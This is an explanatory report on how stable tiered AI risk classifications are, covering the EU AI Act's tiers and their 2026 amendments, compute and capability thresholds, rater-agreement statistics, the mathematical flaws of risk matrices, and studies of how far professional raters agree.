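# How stable tiered AI risk classifications are when context, capability and use change

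## What AI risk tiers are and what makes one stable

An AI risk tier is a category of risk that carries a fixed set of duties. A company whose hiring software counts as "high-risk" under European law will have to run a risk management system, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, while a company selling a spam filter will have almost no duties. Legislators use tiers, and so do AI developers in their internal safety policies. The best-known scheme is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026.

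Regulators adopt tiers largely because their definitions of AI are so broad. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) traces this reasoning through the European Commission's drafting papers for the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system covers many applications that threaten nobody, and putting the same burdens on all of them would violate proportionality, the principle of EU law that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. The drafters kept the broad definition and used tiers to narrow which systems bear the heavier burdens. Classification therefore takes two steps. The first determines whether something is an AI system within the Act's scope, and the second assigns every system in scope to a tier, even if only the residual one at the bottom.

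One drawback is that legislators did much of the risk assessment behind a tier before anyone had built the product. Gasiola calls this an abstract assessment, in contrast to the concrete assessment that a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) makes of its own product. Providers also have a reason to want a low tier, because higher tiers carry more duties. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", where a provider chooses how to measure risk, or adjusts the features being measured, to get a lower result. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but they found no official method for calculating it.

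### Sorting by use, by computation and by capability

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are the next tier down, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes into it. The first covers a system that is a safety component of a product regulated by the product safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight sensitive areas such as employment, education and the administration of justice. Both routes start from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states for it.

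Annex III has an exit. A listed system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, any one of which will do:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a human properly reviews it;
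- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. A provider that claims it must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and must register the system in an EU database.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. For everything else, the Act relies mostly on voluntary codes of conduct.

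The second kind of tier applies to general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their own products, and depends on how much computation went into training them. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission looks for at least 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training, among other signs, before it treats a model as general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and places it in a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. This is only a presumption, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, because the legal test is capability. The Commission can decide to put a model below the threshold into the stricter tier, and it has to change the threshold when technical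 progress makes it obsolete. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes training computation as one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do.

The third kind sorts models directly by capability instead of using a proxy. The main examples are company policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, uses AI Safety Levels adapted from laboratory biosafety levels. A model that would add substantially to the risk of catastrophic misuse moves up to a stricter level, with tighter security and tighter controls on its use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Under both policies, the developer writes the thresholds, arranges the tests and makes the decision.

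Two people should agree most easily on a compute tier, since assigning one is a matter of arithmetic, though usually only the developer has the records needed. However, compute is a distant proxy for danger. A capability level is much more closely related to the danger, but assigning one takes much more judgement about what a test result means.

### Why the four-step pyramid misleads

Most introductions draw the AI Act as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level pyramid for algorithmic systems, which Gasiola thinks may have inspired the EU's version. The European Commission still presents "4 levels of risk" on its *AI Act* page, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in effect do the same, with systems that pose transparency risks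 as one of four categories.

The "limited risk" tier is the main problem, because Article 50 duties attach to things a system does, such as talking to people or generating images, whatever tier the system is in. Article 50(6), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, leaves the high-risk requirements untouched, and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the transparency duties apply cumulatively. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains that emotion recognition, for example, is banned in workplaces and schools and is high-risk everywhere else, where the deployer must also give people the Article 50 notice.

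A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, built on one of the largest models, would also span more than one step of the pyramid. It is high-risk because recruitment is an Annex III use, and it can't be exempted because ranking applicants by their personal traits is profiling. Applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine, and the provider must mark the text the chatbot generates. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

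The Commission's pyramid also has a smaller fault below the high-risk tier. A system that leaves that tier through Article 6(3) is still subject to documentation and registration duties, so it can't belong with the minimal-risk systems, which have no such duties. Gasiola puts these systems in a level of their own, "non-high risk", for a total of four levels that differ from the Commission's four. Gasiola and colleagues count three in their 2026 paper. The number matters little, because someone checking a real system needs the list of duties that apply to it, and the pyramid is a poor way to find them.

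The Act lets employers use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, as an exception to its ban, but it has no general rule for which tier an excepted practice belongs in. Gasiola argues that such a practice should go straight to the high-risk tier, because the danger is just as great as before and the legislators only judged the benefit to be greater. That seems right as policy, but it is an interpretation. Read literally, the Act could place an excepted practice in the lowest tier if it fits neither of the Article 6 routes to high-risk status.

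### The dates now in force

The tiers take effect at different times. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities that providers would depend on were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI.

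| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Two added prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
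| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

So in December 2026 the interviewing chatbot is classified as high-risk, but the only duties its provider owes under the tiers are the transparency ones. Launch dates can also give two products with the same use and the same risk different duties for years. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model stay outside the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

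### Consistency, responsiveness and what upsets them

People who ask for a "stable" tier may want consistency or responsiveness. Consistency means that the same facts get the same tier, regardless of who rates them or when. Responsiveness means that the tier changes when the risk it represents changes. Suppose one auditor places a bank's chatbot outside the high-risk tier in March, and another places it inside in September. The change shows responsiveness if the bank has since let the chatbot decide who gets a loan, but inconsistency if only the auditor has changed.

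A flip is any such change of tier between two ratings, whether or not the risk changed. The number of flips doesn't measure how good a scheme is, because a tier that nobody revisits never flips. Gasiola points out that a system outside the Act's lists stays in the minimal tier even if it turns out to be dangerous in a particular setting, because the Act contains no procedure for reassessing it on those grounds. Its tier is consistent but wrong. Judging a flip, or the lack of one, requires knowing whether the risk changed, which is usually the hardest fact to get.

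A classification can be unstable because the wording of a rule often lets raters interpret it differently. Gasiola treats the four conditions in Article 6(3) as examples, so a provider could justify an exemption on other grounds. But the text makes the exemption depend on meeting one of the four and gives the Commission a separate power to add more, which suggests fairly strongly that the list is closed. Two careful lawyers could disagree on this and put the same system in different tiers.

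Even when raters are careful, a scale can work poorly if its boundaries split groups of similar cases or put very unequal risks in the same tier. A tier may also stop fitting a system when a deployer finds a new use for it or moves it to a new setting, or when a developer makes the model more capable.

Finally, legislators can change the rule while the system stays the same, as the 2026 amendment did in several ways. Without it, a provider of an AI safety component for an industrial machine would have owed the high-risk duties under the AI Act itself. The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The component is still high-risk under Article 6, but its duties will now come from the machinery rules.

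The European Parliament and Council also tried to narrow the term "safety component", on which the product route depends. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer count. But the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving controller in a lift, for example, improves performance but could still count if a malfunction would endanger passengers. The amendment may well take some systems out of the tier, but it is much less clear whether it makes raters agree more often.

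One of the new prohibitions ties a system's tier to its provider's safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. Such a generator can leave the prohibited tier if its provider adds good filters, but it can return if users get around them and the provider does nothing.

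### Measuring agreement between raters

There are standard statistics for measuring disagreement between raters. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same tier. It overstates how reliable they are whenever one tier is much more common than the others, because two people who both say "low-risk" most of the time will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

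kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the raters would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two raters classify 100 systems as low-risk or high-risk. They agree on 80 of them, and each calls 80 systems low-risk. Those totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

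| | B: low-risk | B: high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low-risk | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both raters would answer "low-risk" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "high-risk" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table shows why kappa is so modest despite 80% agreement. At least one rater called 30 systems high-risk, the tier where the duties apply, but they agreed on only 10 of those.

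Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If each rater had split the systems 50–50 and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. If each rater instead called 95 systems low-risk and they agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa slightly negative, and the raters would agree on no high-risk systems. Real portfolios may resemble the second case, given the Commission's view that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Readers therefore always need the full table along with the kappa.

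Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is what would result from pooling all the ratings and pairing them at random. In the worked example, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is about 0.322, which gives an alpha of about 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and because it can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. This matters for ordered tiers because confusing "prohibited" with "minimal" is a worse mistake than confusing it with "high".

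There is no natural line between good and bad agreement scores. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa that many researchers still use, with 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter, and advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions down to 0.667. Neither statistic can show that a tier is correct, since two raters may make the same mistake. Because one AI system can carry several sets of duties at once, a study of the AI Act would do better to ask raters about each set separately than to ask for a single tier.

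## Whether the scale itself can rank risks correctly

Two raters can agree on every case and still rank the risks incorrectly if their shared scale is faulty. One of the most common scales is the risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a risk level. A mathematical proof supports critics of the matrix, and their criticism matters for any AI tier that people assign by scoring likelihood and severity.

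### How a risk matrix works

The rows of the grid are usually bands of likelihood and the columns bands of severity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands in words ("remote"), in rough quantities (about once a year on one site) or in exact ranges (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year). The designer colours each cell, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. An assessor then picks a row and a column for each hazard and reads off the colour.

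Many designers also number the bands and calculate a score for each cell. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. The printed scores fit a weighted sum, 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × severity, although Wall describes them as a weighted product. An "almost certain" and "serious" hazard scores 3.8, a "highly likely" and "catastrophic" one scores 4.0, and both are red. Wall found no explanation for the weights.

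Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the numbers on an ordinal scale only give an order, like places in a race. The step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5, so sums and products of these numbers have no defined meaning.

### Cox's three requirements

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked how well a matrix could reproduce the order of risks if likelihood and severity were real quantities between 0 and 1 and risk were their product. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument, which rests on three requirements.

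Weak consistency, the most modest of the conditions, requires every hazard in a red cell to carry more risk than every hazard in a green cell. This alone means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If they did share an edge, the curve of points with the same risk as the edge's midpoint would slope downwards through both cells, because likelihood times severity is constant along it. Part of the green cell would then be above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be riskier than some red ones.

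Weak consistency also means that no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. Those cells extend down to zero likelihood or zero severity, so each contains hazards whose risk is almost zero and lower than that of some hazards in the green corner. A matrix that meets this requirement therefore needs at least three colours.

Betweenness means that a small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't take a hazard straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. A 2×2 grid always fails this test, because a line can run from the green corner to the red corner through the point where all four cells meet.

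Consistent colouring means that equal risks get equal colours, which no grid can fully achieve. Curves of equal risk slope downwards everywhere, while cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so a border can't follow a curve for any distance. Logarithmic axes would straighten the curves into diagonals, but the borders would still cut across them. Cox therefore applies the requirement only to the extreme colours. If some of the equal-risk curves through a cell also pass through green cells, and none pass through red ones, the cell should be green. The same rule with the colours swapped determines which cells should be red. A cell gets the intermediate colour if it has curves of both kinds or has to separate green from red.

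Together, these requirements leave just one way to colour a 3×3 grid in three colours. Here it is with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, along with the lowest and highest risk that each cell can contain:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green, 0 to 0.33 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 | Red, 0.44 to 1 |
| Medium likelihood | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Yellow, 0.11 to 0.44 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 |
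| Low likelihood | Green, 0 to 0.11 | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Green, 0 to 0.33 |

The left column and bottom row can't be red, and their risks never reach the 0.44 at which red begins, so they must be green. The cells next to them can't be red either, because they would share an edge with green, so only the top right corner can be red. The centre cell must be yellow because a green centre would touch the red corner diagonally and break betweenness. A 4×4 grid also has only one colouring, with four red cells at the top right, green along the left and bottom edges, and yellow everywhere else.

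Even this grid ranks some hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 has a risk of about 0.12 and is rated medium because it falls in the centre cell. A hazard with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.30 has a risk of about 0.29, more than twice as much, but is rated low because it falls in the top left cell. Rating the top left cell medium would fix this error but create others, since that cell also contains hazards with a severity of nearly zero. A finer grid would make the errors smaller, but assessors would have to place hazards in narrower bands, often with little evidence.

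The bottom right cell has to be green, even though it contains the most severe harms, because its likelihood band starts at zero. In the US Army's matrix, this cell is yellow, for hazards rated "almost never" and "catastrophic". Many people would prefer that, but if the band starts at zero, the yellow cell includes catastrophes so unlikely that they carry almost no risk. One solution is to reduce the lowest likelihood cut-off so that only negligible likelihoods remain in the bottom row.

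### Range compression and rankings worse than chance

Range compression is the loss of information when very different risks get the same rating. In the grid above, risks of 0.001 and 0.33 could both be rated green. The problem is worse when the top band has no upper limit. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a matrix whose highest severity band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss would go in the same band as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost from the 2010 Macondo blowout.

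According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The 3×3 grid helps show why, because its yellow range overlaps with both green and red. The colours therefore guarantee the correct order only when one hazard is green and the other red. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, 5/9 are green and 1/9 are red, so the chance of drawing one of each is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. If only one hazard is yellow, the colours often give the correct order but don't guarantee it, and if both hazards are the same colour, the matrix doesn't rank them.

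The ranking can be worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse harms are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a 2×2 grid in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose that the two always add up to 0.75, that the cut-offs are at 0.5, and that risk is likelihood times severity. A hazard with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 is low on both scales and gets a low rating, with a risk of 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.70 and likelihood 0.05 is high on one scale and gets a medium rating, with a risk of only 0.035. All the low-rated hazards on this line have risks above 0.125 and all the medium-rated ones have risks below it, so the matrix misranks every such pair, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

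That line is an extreme case, but negative correlation is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many settings where people use matrices, because risk managers work hardest at making the worst events rare. AI systems may well follow the same pattern, with many small errors and few disasters.

### Tests on published and working matrices

The oil and gas industry provides some of the best evidence about risk matrices that people actually recommend. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, whose work the JPT article summarises, searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. After removing repeated examples, they were left with 30 papers from 2000 or later that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one. Most of these papers used inconsistent colours in their matrices, with some red cells less risky than some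 yellow ones.

They also found that rankings depended on arbitrary choices. Five of the 30 papers gave low numbers to the worst hazards, and the rest gave them high numbers. The direction of the scale can reverse a ranking if people multiply the scores. Suppose that on a five-point scale where 5 is worst, hazard A has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and hazard B has 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so B comes first. If we score the same two hazards with 1 as worst, A has likelihood 5 and severity 1, and B still has 3 for both. The products are again 5 and 9, but now the lower number is worse, so A comes first.

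Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found a similar problem with the width of the bands. When they varied the widths with a single multiplier, a small change could lead to a large change in priorities in most of the set-ups they tried. A regulator who redraws the bands in a tier scheme could therefore move many systems to new tiers even if the systems haven't changed.

The JPT article holds that some of the faults can be corrected, while *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 papers, calls the faults inherent in their structure and recommends abandoning matrices. The evidence partly supports both views, because designers can fix inconsistent colours but no design removes the mismatch between curves and cells. The review covered examples in papers, so it can't show how often these faults led companies to make worse decisions.

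*A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) checks the matrices in 12 drinking water safety templates from around the world against design criteria adapted from earlier research on risk matrices. Eleven of the 12 broke at least one criterion, and the definitions of likelihood and impact varied widely between jurisdictions. The review didn't measure how many water hazards the matrices ranked in the wrong order.

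Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard can reverse the ranking of two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, though, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second spills ten.

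Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the worse-than-chance problem in real data. They chose infections from blood transfusions because drinking water monitoring data are hard to convert into health risks. For 12 infections, they took frequency estimates from Canadian public health reports covering 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities by judgement, from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for the deadliest. Frequency and severity had the negative correlation Cox warned about, at −0.81. The low category also showed range compression, with risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

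The matrix put the real infections in a sensible order. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than anything in the low category. A reversal appeared only after four artificial hazards were generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, well below TT virus, which was rated low with an estimated risk of 10 (or 3 from the data). This shows that a matrix can misrank plausible hazards, but it is fairly weak evidence about how often that happens in practice, and it falls far short of showing that the whole matrix does worse than chance.

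The same data give reason to doubt that the scale ranks risks correctly. HIV has a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, so its risk is 0.1. TT virus, in the mildest severity class, has a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, so its risk is 3, thirty times that of HIV. Few people running a blood bank would set their priorities that way. Either the severity numbers are wrong or multiplying them by frequency misses something.

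Wall thinks that multiplying likelihood by severity leaves out the decision maker's preferences. People can differ over which outcomes count as losses, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so a full account of risk needs a measure of how bad each outcome is to the person deciding. On this view, a matrix that ranks a rare catastrophe above a frequent nuisance isn't necessarily wrong, even when the catastrophe has the lower product, because the person deciding may not count the nuisance as a loss. Someone has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is before anyone can call a ranking mistaken. But the matrix can still misrank risks whatever they decide, as long as more likelihood can make up for less severity, because the lines of equal concern then slope downwards and cross the cell borders.

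### How people read a matrix

A badly coloured matrix might still be useful if it helped people understand the risks. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), using two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Each participant saw two flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which had been reduced more. Each step up in likelihood meant a fivefold increase.

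In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average and people with the text got 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. People with a redesigned matrix, whose cells grew larger towards the top right, averaged 7.75, a statistically significant but very small improvement over the text.

The labels mattered much more. In the second experiment, some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups were told that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the others. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than the other, which participants could read off the new labels, but most of the gain remained when Sutherland and colleagues excluded those questions. With the new labels and a separate key, the plain text scored 10.91,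 about as well as the best matrix, so the benefit came mostly from better numbers and had little to do with the grid.

Most participants had little experience with matrices, so professionals might do better, but experience may not prevent every error. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, describes further studies in which people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform. A tier scheme can't follow that advice, because its boundaries have consequences and providers have good reason to care which side they are on.

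### The defence of matrices

Matrices have defenders, mostly among people who run risk workshops. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot, who also promotes risk assessment software that includes matrices, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of the flaws arise only when people use a matrix in isolation. A manager should make the decisions, using the matrix as support and considering costs as well. For example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen might get a low rating, but a plumber is cheap, so the manager should have it fixed anyway.

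Talbot also blames much of the problem on vague inputs. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a competitor or a file that an employee posts on the company website by accident, and nobody can sensibly give both the same likelihood. Talbot wants assessors to state the consequence, what is at stake, who or what causes the harm, and what happens. This is good advice for AI systems too, because "bias in hiring" is just as hard to rate until someone says who is harmed and how.

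Critics doubt that matrices lead to useful discussion. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when oil industry practitioners told Bratvold that matrices were good communication tools, the reply was that they lead to "the wrong conversation". Vatanpour and colleagues, whose view is closer to Talbot's, would keep matrices to start and focus discussion, provided that the output is never treated as the decision.

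A risk tier can't meet that condition. Once a company's hiring tool is in the high-risk tier, the duties follow automatically, and no manager can weigh the rating against other considerations. The best defence of matrices therefore works for a company deciding which of its AI projects to examine first, but offers little support to a regulator or to a company whose policy attaches fixed duties to each colour.

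### A repair from weather forecasting

Weather services can't leave the decision to a later discussion either, because they have to choose a warning level or issue no warning. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a stricter kind of matrix that deals with a problem Cox's argument leaves aside. Cox places each hazard at a single point, but a real hazard has a range of possible outcomes. A storm could bring moderate, severe or extreme rain, so it isn't clear which column a forecaster should choose.

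One answer is to give a separate probability for each severity category. Suppose that a probability of at least 10% is needed for any warning, and compare two forecasts:

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% |
| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Forecast A leads to no warning because each of its probabilities is under 10%, while Forecast B leads to a yellow warning. But A is clearly the more threatening forecast, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and a real chance of something much worse.

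Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories. "Moderate" becomes "moderate or worse", and "severe" becomes "severe or worse". Forecast A then has probabilities of 27%, 18% and 9%, and B has 11%, 0% and 0%. A's probability is higher in every category, so its warning level can't be lower than B's. For an AI system, an assessor would estimate the probability within a year of at least a minor injury, at least a serious injury, and at least one death, instead of picking one outcome to stand for all of them.

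The categories also need exact limits. In an example for Sydney, the three severity categories start above 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, and the probability cut-offs are 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the warning is the highest level among the marked cells. The level can never fall as likelihood or severity rises. The bottom row and left column always mean no warning, as in Cox's colouring, but here the reason is practical, because the service would be issuing warnings all the time if the lowest likelihood band triggered them.

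The cut-offs themselves can come from the costs of mistakes. If a missed event is as bad as a false alarm, the service should warn at a probability of 50%. If a miss is four times as bad, it should warn at 20%, since the general formula is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Someone still has to judge those costs, but the judgement is now in the open. (Choosing cut-offs for a tier scheme raises further problems, which belong with the design of a reclassification rule.)

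The last part of the repair is a scoring method that rewards honest forecasts. For each cut-off p, a forecaster who says "above" gets a penalty of p if the event doesn't happen, and one who says "below" gets a penalty of 1 − p if it does. A correct call gets no penalty. Suppose the cut-off is 20% and the forecaster believes the probability is 30%. Saying "above" has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and saying "below" has one of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The honest answer has the lower expected penalty, and the same holds for any belief and any cut-off. The score adds up these penalties over the whole matrix, with larger weights for the more important cut-offs.

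In the Sydney example, the forecaster gave a 40% to 70% chance of more than 100 millimetres of rain, and a 10% to 40% chance for each of the two higher amounts. The city got 136 millimetres. With equal weights, the penalty is 0.3 for not giving the lowest amount a chance above 70%, plus 0.1 for each of the two higher amounts, which didn't happen. The total is 0.5. A service can average these scores over many days to see which forecasters are better.

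This is a real improvement, and a scheme for AI could adopt the nested categories and exact cut-offs now. The scoring would be harder to transfer. Rain is common enough to score forecasts against, and some AI harms, such as wrongly rejected loan applications, may be too, but there would be too few AI catastrophes to score forecasts of them this way. The framework also keeps the grid, so range compression remains. Two hazards can still be ranked in the wrong order by expected loss, although a hazard that is worse in every respect can no longer receive a lower level.

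### Which AI tiers have these faults

Any AI tier that comes from a likelihood category and a severity category has the same problems as the risk matrix. This includes a company's internal scheme if staff rate each project on a 5×5 grid and the colour decides which reviews it needs. Krisper describes a similar scheme in the car industry, the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rank how severe a hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The sum of the ranks determines a safety class, which sets the development requirements. Lowering one rank by one step can move a borderline component from class D to class C, which Krisper says halves the development effort. The line between exposure "a few times per year" and "once a month or more often" is far from clear, so raters may disagree.

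The main tiers of the AI Act are based on lists of uses, so they don't need a risk matrix. Hiring software, for example, is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. Compute thresholds don't need a matrix either, because they have only one axis, and the same is true of capability thresholds that depend only on what a model can do. But a provider might well use a matrix to support a claim to the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The four conditions in Article 6(3) limit this, since they mostly concern the system's role in a decision.

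A list of uses compresses the range of risk at least as much as a matrix does, because it puts a tool that ranks applicants for one small bakery in the same tier as one that ranks applicants for half the employers in a country. It can also rank systems wrongly. A dangerous use that nobody thought to list stays in the lowest tier, as Gasiola warned, and a nearly harmless system stays in the high-risk tier if its use is listed, unless the exemption applies. These mistakes are harder to find than those in a matrix. Cox could prove that a grid misranks risks because its designers had specified likelihoods and severities. A list contains neither, so anyone checking its ranking has to estimate the risks independently.

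## How far raters agree in engineering and medicine

Anyone who checks a tier by estimating the risk independently should first know how far apart two such estimates tend to be. Researchers have tested this by asking several people or teams to rate the same case. Agreement was usually poor, even among professionals, but some of the causes were fairly easy to fix.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

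*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a particularly detailed test. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams each analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams were professionals from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. All had the same documents, and they could visit the site once and ask its staff questions.

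Six of the teams estimated how often each accident on a common list would happen. For the rupture of a ten-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. The project's coordinators found that many of the reasons for this spread had nothing to do with how dangerous the pipe was. One team counted 10 metres of pipe, and others counted 800 or 900. One team assumed the pipe was in use 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20.

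The coordinators then gave everyone the same basic facts, such as pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Accident | First estimates | With shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a four-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
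| Failure at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Sharing the facts removed most of the disagreement about pipes, but much less of the disagreement about unloading arms, which connect a ship or truck to the plant. One team had split the failure at the truck's arm into four causes. It had data for only one and guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its final estimate. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest.

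Disagreement about the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's arm, but their own figures show a wider spread for the truck's tank and the ship's arm.

The teams agreed much better on the ranking of the accidents by likelihood. In the first round, all six that estimated frequencies picked the same accident as the least likely, and four of them picked a failure at the ship's arm as the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures would have to coincide before an accident could happen. It put the failure at the ship's arm among the *least* likely accidents because that one would take more than three. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting safety barriers ignores how strong each barrier is.

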